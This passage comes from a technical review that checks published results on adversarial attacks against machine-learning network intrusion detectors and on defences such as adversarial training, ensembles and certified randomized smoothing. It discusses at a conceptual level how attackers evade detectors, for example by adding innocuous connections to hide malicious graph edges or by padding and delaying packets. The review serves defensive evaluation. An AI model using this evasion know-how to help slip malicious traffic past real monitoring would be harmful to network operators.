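An attacker who knows the system should therefore aim for a confident wrong answer and ignore the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi instead use adaptive attacks designed to lower the score while keeping the flow misclassified.

### Checking the AMDS results

The main tests use CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 77 features. The robustness table compares AMDS with the same six classifiers voting without the extra layers:

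| Attack | Accuracy, standard ensemble | Accuracy, AMDS | Altered flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD, L∞ | 95.5% | 93.4% | 1.8% |
| PGD, L2 | 83.4% | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| First adaptive attack | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Improved adaptive attack | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

Olukola and Rahimi conclude that AMDS stays 94.4% accurate against an attacker with full knowledge, with an attack success rate of 4.2%. They don't make the comparisons below, which are inferences from their published figures. Some of the oddities may have harmless causes.

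An L∞ PGD attack should lower accuracy at least as much as an L2 PGD attack with the same numerical budget, because it can make every change available to the L2 attack. With a budget of 0.02, the L2 attack can't move any single feature by more than 0.02, while the L∞ attack can move all 77 features by that amount, which gives an L2 distance of 0.18. But in Olukola and Rahimi's main comparison, which uses this budget for both attacks and has slightly different figures from those above, the standard ensemble is 95.9% accurate under L∞ PGD and 82.6% accurate under L2 PGD. With 500 flows per attack, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If both attacks used the same flows, the L∞ attack missed changes that would have cut accuracy to 82.6% or lower.

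Olukola and Rahimi call L2 PGD the weak attack because its 16.6% success rate was below their 50% target. That figure is the same as the standard ensemble's error rate under the attack. The ensemble's error rate was only 4.9% under FGSM and 4.5% under L∞ PGD, yet Olukola and Rahimi treat those attacks as effective. The CW attack was also surprisingly weak for an attack with no fixed budget, leaving the ensemble 92.6% accurate.

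These may be transfer attacks. Four of the six classifiers are built from decision trees, which have no gradients, so Olukola and Rahimi probably computed the gradient-based attacks on another model, although they don't name one. The attacks could have passed the 50% target on that model and then mostly failed against the ensemble. CW would transfer especially badly here, because Olukola and Rahimi set its confidence margin to zero, which lets it stop as soon as the other model makes a mistake. If these are transfer attacks, the figures are valid for that transfer test but are weak evidence of how the ensemble would fare against an attack computed on all six classifiers.

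The adaptive attacks should have done at least as much damage as the static ones, but AMDS was 94.4% accurate under the improved adaptive attack, the stronger of the two, and 80.5% accurate under L2 PGD, a static attack. An adaptive attack that causes fewer misclassifications could still be more useful to an attacker if it avoided detection. L2 PGD caused errors on 19.5% of flows, and AMDS flagged 14.0%, so at least 5.5% were misclassified and not flagged. For the improved adaptive attack, that share is at most 5.6%, so it could have beaten L2 PGD on this measure by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

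The search may have failed. The improved attack started from FGSM examples, which had already reduced AMDS's accuracy to 94.6%, and lowered it by only another 0.2 points. Neither adaptive attack reduced the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that an attacker can't easily lower all three signals while keeping the flow misclassified. They could test this by rerunning the attack without requiring misclassification. If it still couldn't lower the score, the search would probably be at fault. The score may also have had little room to fall, since AMDS flagged only 2.4% of the original FGSM flows. In that case the classifiers were the main obstacle, and the attack targeted the wrong layer.

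That detection rate is itself hard to explain. A detector that flagged 10% of all flows at random would catch 10% of the altered ones, but AMDS caught 2.4% under FGSM and 1.8% under L∞ PGD. Olukola and Rahimi nevertheless report an AUC of 0.943 for both attacks. AUC, the area under a curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, is the probability that a random altered flow gets a higher score than a random clean one. If a threshold flags 10% of clean flows and 2.4% of altered ones, the AUC can be at most

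0.1 × 0.024 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.902

The fast path could explain the discrepancy. The AUC may come from scoring every flow, while the detection rates may come from the full cascade, which never scores most flows. The cascade's false-positive rate would then be below 10% as well, but Olukola and Rahimi don't report it. The AUC of 0.943 would then describe only the score, not the full cascade that an operator would run.

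The 4.2% success rate reported for attacks on AMDS seems to be the standard ensemble's error rate. It equals the ensemble's error under the improved adaptive attack (100 − 95.8), while AMDS's error is 5.6%. The 2.1% reported for the first adaptive attack also equals the ensemble's error, while AMDS's is 3.9%. The reported rates might instead count only flows that were mislabelled and not flagged. That would be consistent with the table, but both exact matches with the ensemble's errors would then be a coincidence. AMDS is also less accurate than the standard ensemble in every row of the robustness table.

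### Where the AMDS gain comes from

In the main comparison, AMDS has an average accuracy of 84.8% over seven attacks, compared with 80.9% for the standard ensemble. The whole gain comes from Injection, which adds random noise to every feature, and Morphing, which raises every feature by 5% of its standard deviation. Neither attack uses gradients. AMDS raises accuracy from 54.5% to 83.8% under Injection and from 49.1% to 55.2% under Morphing. On the other five attacks, its average accuracy is 1.6 points lower than the standard ensemble's, and on clean traffic it is 2 points lower.

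AMDS learned its weights from examples of both Injection and Morphing. A rival ensemble was adversarially trained only on PGD examples, so comparing its 80.3% average with AMDS's isn't fair. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that they don't know how AMDS would handle unfamiliar attacks.

The Morphing result is also a reason to check the 94.4% figure. Morphing needs no knowledge of the model, yet AMDS misclassifies 44.8% of the flows that Morphing alters. The features have unit variance after scaling, so Morphing moves each one by 0.05, which is 2.5 times the budget of the PGD attacks. Accuracy could fall that steeply between 0.02 and 0.05, or the attacks at 0.02 could have missed most of the changes that cause misclassification. Running the same attacks at several budgets would help show which explanation is correct.

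They did vary the budget on UNSW-NB15, where the standard ensemble averaged only 52.9% accuracy under attack. They attribute this low accuracy to the dataset's 190 features, which by their estimate make a budget of 0.02 about 1.57 times as strong as on the first dataset. Halving the budget should then have made the attacks weaker than on the first dataset, but the ensemble's accuracy was 51.5%. The drop from 52.9% could be chance, and Injection and Morphing don't depend on this budget. But even if those two attacks always succeeded, accuracy under the other five averaged no more than 72%, compared with 92.5% on the first dataset. Something other than the budget probably accounts for much of the difference.

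Olukola and Rahimi caution that testing against two adaptive attacks doesn't guarantee robustness and that a more sophisticated attacker might find a way through. They report a 95% confidence interval of 74.1% to 92.5% for overall accuracy, which reflects how much the results differ between attacks. They promise to release the code and models once the paper is accepted. Other researchers could then find out which model produced the gradients and attack the fast path directly.

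### When an attack has nothing to hide

Some intrusion detectors represent the network as a graph, with hosts as nodes and connections as edges, and flag suspicious edges. Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, rebuilt five graph-based systems and compared them on four datasets. The original evaluations used only clean traffic, but Wang and colleagues had tried the same kind of attack in a re-evaluation before Zhao and Hassan's study.

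Zhao and Hassan attacked three of the systems by adding innocuous-looking connections around a malicious one until the detector stopped flagging it. The added connections had to stay unflagged too. The attack used the detector's gradients to choose which connections to add, up to a limit of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50.

They counted success only over malicious edges that the detector had flagged before the attack. In four of the twelve combinations of detector and dataset, it had flagged none, so there was no success rate to report. The other eight came out as follows:

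| Detector and dataset | Malicious edges flagged before the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 | All hidden with 2 added connections |
| VGRNN, LANL | 371 | All hidden with 2 |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 3 | All hidden with 2 |
| Euler, LANL | 407 | All hidden with 5 |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 | All hidden with 10 |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 | All hidden with 20 |
| VGRNN, OpTC | not given | 12.5% hidden with 2, 93.8% with 50 |
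| Argus, CI-2017 | 145 | None hidden with up to 50 |

Before the attack, VGRNN flagged only 3 of the 119 malicious edges that Zhao and Hassan tried on CI-2017, a version of CIC-IDS-2017 with corrected labels. Counting all 119 would have credited the attack with 116 edges that the detector had already missed.

Reporting success rates at several budgets also reveals more than reporting the rate at one. VGRNN on OpTC looks fairly robust when the attacker can add two connections, but with 50 the attack nearly always succeeds. Zhao and Hassan consider Argus resistant on CI-2017. They may be right, but by the standards of Carlini and colleagues, a success rate of zero at every budget is also a reason to check the attack. A tester could try larger budgets or see whether randomly chosen connections ever hide an edge.

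The attack couldn't run on the other two systems because their released code has no scoring step from which it could take gradients. Zhao and Hassan insist that this is not evidence of robustness, and they apply the same rule to GIDS-Lite, their own simple detector, which has no graph network to attack. The rule also matters for layered defences, because an ensemble of decision trees that PGD can't attack directly might still be vulnerable to ZOO or a transfer attack.

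All of these budgets are for an attacker with full access to the detector. An attacker can easily add a few connections from a compromised host, but needs the detector's gradients or a good surrogate to choose them this well.

Zhao and Hassan also found that the detection threshold could change a result as much as an attack. Argus and Euler set their thresholds from a random sample of the training data. Over ten repetitions with different samples, Euler's detection rate on one dataset varied by 70.4 percentage points. Another system, Pikachu, set its threshold using the labelled test data, and its detection rate on LANL fell by 66.4 points when Zhao and Hassan fixed the threshold in advance. An attack success rate from a single run could therefore reflect the threshold more than the defence. Their code is public, so others can repeat the runs.

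### Plotting performance against the budget

In *Adversarial robustness evaluation of hybrid CNN-LSTM-transformer NIDS on evolving threats*, González-Ramos, Abril and colleagues (2026) propose a standard protocol for testing intrusion detectors. The tester runs FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at increasing perturbation budgets (ε) and plots a "security curve" of the detector's performance against ε. They applied the protocol to a neural network that combines three architectures, using UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS-2017 and a newer dataset of traffic from connected devices. They also compared the network with PGD-based adversarial training to measure how much accuracy on unaltered traffic is lost in gaining robustness.

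A security curve lets a reader easily check whether PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM and whether the damage grows with the perturbation budget ε. Olukola and Rahimi report results at only one ε on their main dataset, so a reader can make only the first check there.

González-Ramos and colleagues end their curve at a budget of ε = 0.05, which they call an operational limit. If an attack still fails often at that point, the curve can't show whether it would succeed with a larger budget or has stopped working altogether. For a layered defence, the plot would also need a line for an adaptive attack on the complete system.

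## Adversarial training and certified bounds

Adversarial training provided most of the improvement in Soltani and colleagues' layered system, and many other defences for intrusion detectors include it. The designer alters malicious flows, keeps them labelled as malicious, and trains the detector to flag them. The protection depends on which attack produced the altered flows and which model the attack was computed on. A certified bound is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the detector's decision on a given flow, whichever attack produces the change.

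### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes within an L∞ budget, and E is the average over training flows x and their labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation.

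Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so designers approximate the solution with an attack such as PGD. At each training step, they attack the current model and update its parameters to reduce the loss on the altered flows. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) estimate in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that this takes eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

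A method that takes less computation is to run the attack once, add the altered flows to the training data and train the detector again. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this adversarial retraining. The altered flows can also come from an attack on a different model, which is the only option when the attack needs gradients and the detector has none.

A small example shows what can go wrong with a fixed batch. Suppose benign flows lie near (0.4, 0.4), malicious flows lie near (0.8, 0.8), and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3. The detector flags a flow if x₁ is above 0.6. FGSM lowers x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, because x₂ does not affect the decision. The detector accepts the altered flow, (0.5, 0.8).

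The designer now adds many flows like (0.5, 0.8) to the training data and labels them malicious. A new detector that flags any flow with x₂ above 0.6 would classify all the training data correctly, including the old attacks. But an attacker who lowers x₂ to 0.5 would evade it every time.

Training with fresh attacks would expose that weakness and then the hardest case, (0.5, 0.5). A detector that flags a flow if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.9 catches every flow the attacker can produce, but it also flags a benign flow at (0.5, 0.45), which both earlier detectors would have accepted.

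### A fixed batch made on another model

Alatawi's complete defence, AR-NIDS, trains on a fixed batch of altered flows. The eight attacks, all computed on one feed-forward network, produced 1,026,127 altered flows from the malicious records in NF-UQ-NIDS. Of these, 820,903 went into the training data and 205,224 into the test data. The detector labels each flow as normal, attack or adversarial, and an altered flow evades it only if it is labelled normal.

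Alatawi retrained the models this way, and the retrained models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.25. Of these, LGBM, a boosted-tree method, had the best Robustness Index, so the final ensemble consists of LGBM models. Its average ASR was 0.03.

The size of the improvement is less clear, because the paper gives the undefended models an average ASR of 0.56 in the body but 0.41 in the abstract and conclusion. The recall figures support 0.56. On average, the undefended models catch 87% of the 230,879 unaltered attack flows in the test data but only 67% when the altered flows are included, which implies that the models miss about 56% of the altered flows.

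The same calculation gives undefended LGBM an ASR of about 0.25. Much of the drop from 0.56 to 0.03 therefore comes from choosing LGBM, to which these attacks transfer poorly, and 0.25 is the fairer baseline. A single adversarially trained LGBM model has a Robustness Index of 0.95, so its ASR is at most about 0.17. Combining several such models can account for at most 14 percentage points of the reduction.

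Even the fairer comparison is weak evidence of robustness, because Alatawi tested the ensemble with the attacks it had trained on and didn't recompute them against the ensemble. In the two-feature example, this is like testing the new detector with more flows at (0.5, 0.8).

Training with a separate "adversarial" label also teaches the detector to recognise traces of the attack tools, since it has to tell altered attacks from ordinary ones. For example, FGSM moves every feature that affects the loss by the same amount. A feature that is zero in all real flows might become 0.1, which a decision tree can detect with a single threshold. An attacker who uses another tool, or sends real packets, might leave no such value.

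AR-NIDS's second model, which identifies the attack used to alter each flow, almost never confuses FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or ZOO with another attack, and its F1 for each of the other four attacks is between 0.93 and 0.95. These scores cover all 205,224 altered test flows, including those that the ensemble classifies as normal. In the deployed system, the 27% of ZOO flows that evade the ensemble would never reach the second model. The second model can recognise ZOO almost perfectly because it only has to distinguish ZOO from seven other attacks, whereas the ensemble has to distinguish ZOO's output from normal traffic.

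Alatawi limits the claim to these attacks and the transfer setting, and notes that the results concern altered feature records, not packets. The second model can only choose among the eight attacks, so its accuracy doesn't apply to an unfamiliar one. Alatawi plans future work on other attack settings, attacks that respect protocol rules, and attack types the second model wasn't trained on. Since the code is public, other researchers could already train the ensemble on seven attacks and test it on the eighth, or run HopSkipJump directly against the ensemble.

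### Fresh examples from a short attack

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, train with fresh examples. Their method, LARAR, runs PGD against the current model on every batch. It also measures how much the attack disturbs each of the network's two hidden layers (layers of the neural network, not separate defences). If h(x) is a layer's output for the original flow and h(x′) its output for the altered one, the layer's vulnerability score is the average of

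‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

LARAR adds these scores to the loss, each multiplied by a weight learned during training. This is meant to penalise more vulnerable layers more heavily.

The table gives accuracy on UNSW-NB15. The middle row is an existing adversarial training method that doesn't look at individual layers.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
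| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

These results look far worse than those of AR-NIDS, but the test is much harder because FGSM and PGD here use the gradients of the model under test and can move each feature by 0.3 standard deviations. LARAR therefore isn't necessarily the weaker defence, but the detector still performs poorly under attack. With only two labels, always choosing the more common one would be right at least half the time.

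PGD does less damage than FGSM against the two adversarially trained networks, although it should do at least as much when both have access to the model. The settings probably explain this. PGD starts at a random point within the budget of 0.3 and takes ten steps of 0.01, so it can move each feature by no more than 0.1 from its starting point. A feature can reach the edge of the budget in the harmful direction only if it starts within 0.1 of that edge, which has a one-in-six chance of happening. FGSM moves features straight to the edge. A longer PGD attack would probably lower the accuracies in the table.

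The weak attack also affects training, because LARAR learns from examples made with the same ten steps. The budget rises gradually from zero to 0.3 over twenty passes through the data, so in the later passes the attack can't cover the range it is supposed to search. The network then trains on examples milder than the worst case in the formula.

The adaptive weights don't work as described either. Each layer's vulnerability score is positive, so training can always reduce the total loss by lowering the weight on that score. Both weights start at 1 and end near −19. By the end of training, the negative weights make the term reward vulnerability to attack instead of penalising it. Nasir and colleagues interpret the large negative weights as stronger pressure to reduce vulnerability.

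The final weights seem to reflect little more than the length of training. LARAR uses the Adam optimiser, which scales its steps so that a parameter pushed steadily in one direction moves by about the learning rate each time. With 65,865 training flows in batches of 64, twenty passes take 20,600 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that starts at 1 and is pushed steadily down would end at about −19.6, close to the reported values of −19.3 and −19.1.

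The vulnerability scores fell during training, by 20% in the first layer and 34% in the second. Another part of the loss penalises differences between the second layer's outputs for original and altered flows, which could explain some of the improvement. When Nasir and colleagues tested the components separately, the adaptive weights gave the largest gain, raising accuracy under attack to 30.87%. If the weights mainly reflect the number of training steps, something else must explain that gain.

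LARAR is also meant to flag altered flows early, by checking whether a layer's vulnerability score exceeds a threshold. But calculating the score requires both the altered flow and its original, and an operator has only the flow that arrived.

As expected, the transfer attack does less damage than the two attacks that use the model's own gradients, so this comparison shows no sign of severe gradient masking. Each pass through the data took 3.3 minutes, compared with 2.8 for the existing adversarial method and 1.2 for ordinary training. Nasir and colleagues leave new adaptive attacks to future work.

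### Training on records that no traffic could produce

AR-NIDS and LARAR both train on altered feature records, many of which may not correspond to any real traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether this kind of training still protects against realistic attacks. One of their three tests used botnet traffic, which comes from infected machines under an attacker's control.

They trained neural networks to detect three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, from the CTU-13 dataset. For each botnet they trained one network normally, one against PGD, and one against FENCE, an attack that keeps related features consistent. None of the PGD examples satisfied the known constraints on the features, and all of the FENCE examples did. They then attacked all the networks with FENCE:

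| Botnet | FENCE flows caught, ordinary training | After PGD training | After FENCE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |

Training on impossible records worked as well as training on realistic ones. It also cost less detection on unaltered traffic. On Virut, for example, the area under the curve (AUC) fell from 79.96% to 78.75% with PGD training and to 71.91% with FENCE training. PGD was about eight times faster at generating examples. (The paper's text also gives a gain of 96% and a final accuracy of 99.70%, which don't match the table.)

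PGD and FENCE exploited the same weakness. They moved flows in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. Both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A network that had learned to resist PGD on that feature could also resist FENCE.

The perfect scores count only botnet flows, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. AUC doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well the detector ranks flows, not how many benign flows it flags at its threshold. On Rbot, the AUC was only 63.52% even before any attack, and random guessing would give 50%.

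FENCE also uses gradients, so it could fail if training had made the gradients useless. A gradient-free attack and a larger budget would help rule this out. FENCE keeps the features consistent but doesn't alter packets, so the experiment doesn't test an attack on real traffic.

The result didn't carry over to Windows malware. A random forest caught 76.25% of the malware altered by AIMED, an attack that keeps the programs working. Retraining on PGD examples raised this only to 76.83%, and quadrupling the number of those examples made no difference. Retraining on AIMED's own examples raised it to 95.24%. Here PGD and AIMED moved the features in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.39.

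Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help only when they resemble the realistic ones. That is reasonable, but the two experiments also trained their models differently. The botnet networks faced fresh PGD attacks throughout training, whereas the random forest received one fixed batch of PGD examples computed on a separate neural network. This could explain some of the difference in results, but it can't explain all of it, because a fixed batch from AIMED worked well.

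Before adversarially training an intrusion detector, it is useful to check whether PGD changes features in the same direction as real packets can. If it does, easily generated PGD examples may be enough. The directions may differ a great deal when an attacker can only delay and pad packets, because this moves a few features together and leaves others fixed.

### Training on possible traffic

The alternative is to restrict the inner maximum to changes that an attacker could make to packets. If p is the packet sequence, T a permitted transformation and φ the feature extraction, the training problem becomes

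min_θ E [ max_T L(θ, φ(T(p)), y) ]

Jin and Apostolaki approximate this with PANTS, their tool for finding packet sequences that mislead a classifier. They train the classifier normally, then generate altered sequences against it, add these to the training data and fine-tune the classifier. They repeat the process, so later sequences target the improved classifier. The method doesn't need gradients from the classifier, so it also works with random forests.

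The number of altered sequences generated for each original ranges from 1.16 to 180, depending on the classifier and the attacker's abilities. Sequences that failed to mislead the classifier are kept too, because they often lie closer to the decision boundary than the original does and help to place that boundary more precisely.

Jin and Apostolaki report that this makes the classifiers 52.7% more robust, even against attackers with abilities that the training didn't include, without reducing their accuracy. They also found it 142% more effective than training on sequences from Amoeba, an attack based on reinforcement learning. They suggest that Amoeba's sequences are less useful for training because it keeps exploiting the same weakness instead of finding others.

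The 52.7% figure doesn't give the remaining success rate. Halving the success rate would still let 40% of attacks through if it started at 80%, or 10% if it started at 20%. The figure also covers three kinds of traffic classifier, not only intrusion detection. Still, testing with different attacker abilities is harder than the test AR-NIDS faced, because the training doesn't include examples of everything in the test.

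PANTS generates about 1.7 sequences a second, so a single process would take around 16 hours to generate 100,000. The work is easy to split across many machines. Operators rarely retrain these classifiers, but a detector that must keep up with changing traffic would need new sequences more often.

Jin and Apostolaki seem to disagree with Dyrmishi and colleagues about whether training on unrealistic examples helps. In Jin and Apostolaki's PANTS experiments, standard PGD training reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic and did little for robustness. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments on botnet traffic, PGD training barely reduced accuracy and gave complete robustness. One important difference is that Jin and Apostolaki replaced every training example with a PGD version, while Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped PGD as soon as an example crossed the decision boundary, a milder variant designed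 to preserve accuracy. The tasks also differed, so neither result settles what PGD training would do for another detector.

### Proving a bound with random noise

All of these robustness figures depend on the attacks used in the test. Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness against every attack within its budget, including those not yet invented.

Randomized smoothing builds a new, smoothed detector from an existing one. It makes many copies of a flow, adds random noise to the features of each, and runs the original detector on all the copies. The smoothed detector flags the flow if the original detector flags more than half of the copies. The noise usually comes from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every feature.

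The guarantee comes from the overlap between clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker moves the flow a short distance, its cloud moves by the same distance, and most of the new cloud covers the same region as the old one. The share of flagged copies therefore can't change much. If the original detector flags a share p of the copies, then after a change of size d, measured as L2 distance, it must still flag at least

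Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This share stays above one half, and the decision stays the same, as long as d is smaller than the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

In the earlier hypothetical detector with five scaled features, the malicious flow of 700 packets in 120 seconds has z = 0.71. With σ = 0.1, the detector flags about 94.9% of the noisy copies of this flow. Φ⁻¹(0.949) is 1.63, so R = 0.1 × 1.63 = 0.163. No change with an L2 distance below 0.163 can make the smoothed detector accept the flow.

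The detector is linear, so the answer is easy to check. The flow's distance from the decision boundary is z divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.71/4.36, which is also 0.163. For a detector with a curved boundary, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance.

In practice the tester has to estimate p by sampling. If the detector flags 949 of 1,000 copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.92, which reduces the certified radius to 0.14. Even if the detector flagged all 1,000 copies, the radius could not exceed about 0.25. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to 0.38, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by only about half.

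Smoothing also adds computation during everyday operation. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, so an operator who wants it for each decision must run the original detector on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of every flow. A larger σ allows larger certified radii, but noisier copies are harder to classify, and accuracy on ordinary traffic can suffer.

A certified decision can also be wrong. If the smoothed detector mistakes an attack for benign traffic, a large radius only means it would make the same mistake on similar flows. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test flows that the detector classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size.

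### Fitting the guarantee to traffic

An L2 radius treats all features alike, which suits traffic badly. If the attacker in the example only delays packets, only the duration and packet rate change. The certified radius of 0.163 covers delays that stretch the flow from 120 to about 161 seconds, but the detector would still flag it up to 244 seconds. The certificate is conservative because it must also hold for the most damaging direction, which changes all five features at once in a way that real packets may be unable to produce.

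*BARS* (2023) addresses part of this problem by using different noise for each feature. If feature i has noise σᵢ and the attacker changes it by δᵢ, the guarantee covers every change for which

√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball, and extends further along features with more noise. In the example, the designer might set σ to 0.2 for duration and rate and to 0.05 for the other three features. The detector flags 92.9% of the noisy copies, and the longest certified delay increases:

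| | Longest duration of the delayed flow |
|---|---|
| Certified, equal noise | 161 s |
| Certified, more noise on timing | 211 s |
| Flagged by the detector | 244 s |

The extra reach has a price. If the attacker changes only the packet count, the certified change falls from 0.163 to 0.073.

BARS chooses its noise automatically. A component called the distribution transformer turns standard noise into noise suited to the features. A search then adjusts how the noise varies between features (its shape) and its overall scale to enlarge the certified region. According to *BARS*, existing certification methods did poorly on traffic because its features are so varied, the models differ in design, and the systems operate in adversarial conditions. BARS makes no assumption about the model's design. In tests on three traffic-analysis systems, it gave tighter guarantees than the methods it was compared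 with.

Some features have no sensible scale for noise. A protocol field might use 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, so a value of 6.3 would be meaningless. In *MARS*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point to this mixture of numeric and non-numeric values in traffic data and propose another form of smoothing that adapts its noise to intrusion detectors.

BARS still guarantees the decision only against changes to features, not to packets. Jin and Apostolaki object that this leaves no way to describe what a particular attacker can do. They say BARS fails to cover the addition of a single dummy packet, which can change the packet count, the byte total and the shortest gap between packets all at once.

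*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee that more closely matches what attackers do to traffic. It distinguishes additive changes, such as padding or delaying packets, from discrete changes, such as inserting dummy packets. Earlier certificates didn't handle the two kinds together well. CertTA accounts for both when it generates the random copies, and it derives a region within which no combination of padding, delay and insertion changes the decision.

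CertTA lets an operator state a guarantee in terms of what a sender can do, such as how much padding and delay the detector tolerates along with a given number of dummy packets. Yan and colleagues tested it with six traffic-analysis models, two datasets and three categories of attack that combine these changes. They report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods, including BARS. CertTA also works with different model designs and flow representations.

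The guarantee doesn't cover padding or delay beyond the certified limits, even if the attack would still work with it. A bound on padding, delay and insertion also doesn't cover an attacker who changes protocol flags, as PLAA does, or who spreads one attack over several connections so that it reaches the detector as several smaller flows. If a monitor cuts traffic into time windows, as in the phantom state attack, a certificate for one window's record doesn't cover packets that the attacker has moved into the next.

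### Certificates and attack results

Jin and Apostolaki prefer adversarial training to certification. They argue that certified robustness can't match the robustness that adversarially trained models show under attack, and that robustness under attack is a better guide to the real risk.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the detection rate under attack, and the best known attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a detector has certified decisions on 60% of malicious flows and the best known attack leaves 85% of them detected. A perfect attacker within the same budget would leave between 60% and 85% detected. The gap may come from a pessimistic certificate, a weak attack or both, and only tighter certificates or stronger attacks can narrow it. AR-NIDS has an upper bound of 97%, from one set of transferred attacks, and no lower bound.

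A low certified figure is also less of a drawback in some layered systems. If any single layer can raise an alert, one layer certified to flag a flow within some radius guarantees that the whole system will flag it within that radius, whatever the other layers do. A majority vote of three needs two layers with certificates for the same flow, and the guarantee holds only for changes that both certificates cover. If the system raises an alert only when all layers flag the flow, every layer needs a certificate.

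A designer can also smooth the whole system at once, because smoothing needs only the system's final decisions. The noisy copies of each flow then pass through every layer, including any screen for tampering. Such a screen may flag many copies simply because they are noisy, whether the original flow is malicious or benign. The system would then have large certified radii for attacks but an unacceptably high false-positive rate.

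## Ensembles and voting

Many layered detectors let several models vote, in the hope that a flow altered to fool one model won't fool most of the others. Whether this works depends on how differently the models fail, which model the attacker used to compute the alteration, and how the system counts the votes.

### Why models disagree and attacks still transfer

Suppose benign flows lie near (0.3, 0.3) and malicious flows near (0.8, 0.8). Detector A flags a flow if x₁ is above 0.55, detector B if x₂ is above 0.55, and detector C if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.1. All three classify the ordinary flows correctly. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 runs FGSM on one detector and sends the result to all three:

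| Detector attacked | Altered flow | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.8) | benign | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | benign | benign | benign | benign |

The attack on A changes only the feature that A uses, so B and C outvote A. The attack on C changes both features and evades all three detectors, even though the attacker knew nothing about A or B. Models trained on the same data tend to place benign traffic in similar regions of feature space, so moving a flow towards those regions usually lowers all their scores. Diverse models protect well against an alteration that exploits a quirk of one model, but much less against one that makes the flow resemble benign traffic.

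In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) tested how much diversity among classifiers helps an ensemble that labels images. They trained up to 72 classifiers, each on images transformed in a different way, such as by rotation, shifting or noise removal, and combined their outputs. Against attacks designed without regard to the defence, ensembles that mixed types of transformation usually performed better than ensembles of the same size that used only rotations or only shifts.

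The advantage shrank when the attacker knew about the vote. Meng and colleagues ran FGSM against a version that used majority voting. Its error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than an undefended model's, and no lower against the weakest alterations. The attack took about five times as long per image, which matters little to an attacker who computes alterations in advance. A longer attack would probably have done more damage.

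Giving each model different features doesn't guarantee protection. *TAD* (2022) describes an intrusion detector whose neural networks each read their own subset of the features, and tests it by attacking each network separately, using that network's features. The CW attack cut the whole detector's F1 on NSL-KDD from 81% to 15%. An attacker who can alter all the subsets doesn't need a single change that transfers between networks.

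### When a majority vote helps the attacker

Alatawi also built ensembles without adversarial training, from nine models that did well on clean traffic. Seven of them use decision trees and two are neural networks. Three methods of combining them gave these average attack success rates (ASR) over the eight attacks:

| Method | ASR |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.60 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.55 |
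| A further model trained on the nine outputs | 0.52 |
| Average of all fifteen single models | 0.56 |

The ensembles did about as well as a typical single model. Recall figures for the nine members imply ASRs from about 0.25 for LGBM to 0.82 for the neural network Alatawi used to compute the attacks, with a mean of 0.55. Every ensemble therefore did much worse than its best member.

These ensembles accept 98% of PGD flows and 95% of FGSM flows, but only 13% of JSMA flows and 9% of those from the L∞ version of CW. Alatawi attributes the high figures to weaknesses that the members share. That is plausible, but a majority vote can produce the same pattern when the members fail independently.

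A majority vote can make attacks more or less successful, depending on how often they fool the individual models. If an attack fools each of nine independent models 82% of the time, it fools at least five of them about 99% of the time. If it fools each model 20% of the time, it fools a majority about 2% of the time. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88 across the fifteen single models, so a majority vote was likely to make these attacks more successful.

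The system would have stopped more of these attacks if it had raised an alert whenever any of the nine models did, because its ASR could not then have exceeded LGBM's 0.25. This rule would also have produced more false alarms. LGBM's balanced accuracy and recall imply that it flags roughly 6% of benign flows, compared with about 1% for the random forest. Some of LGBM's apparent robustness may come from flagging more traffic.

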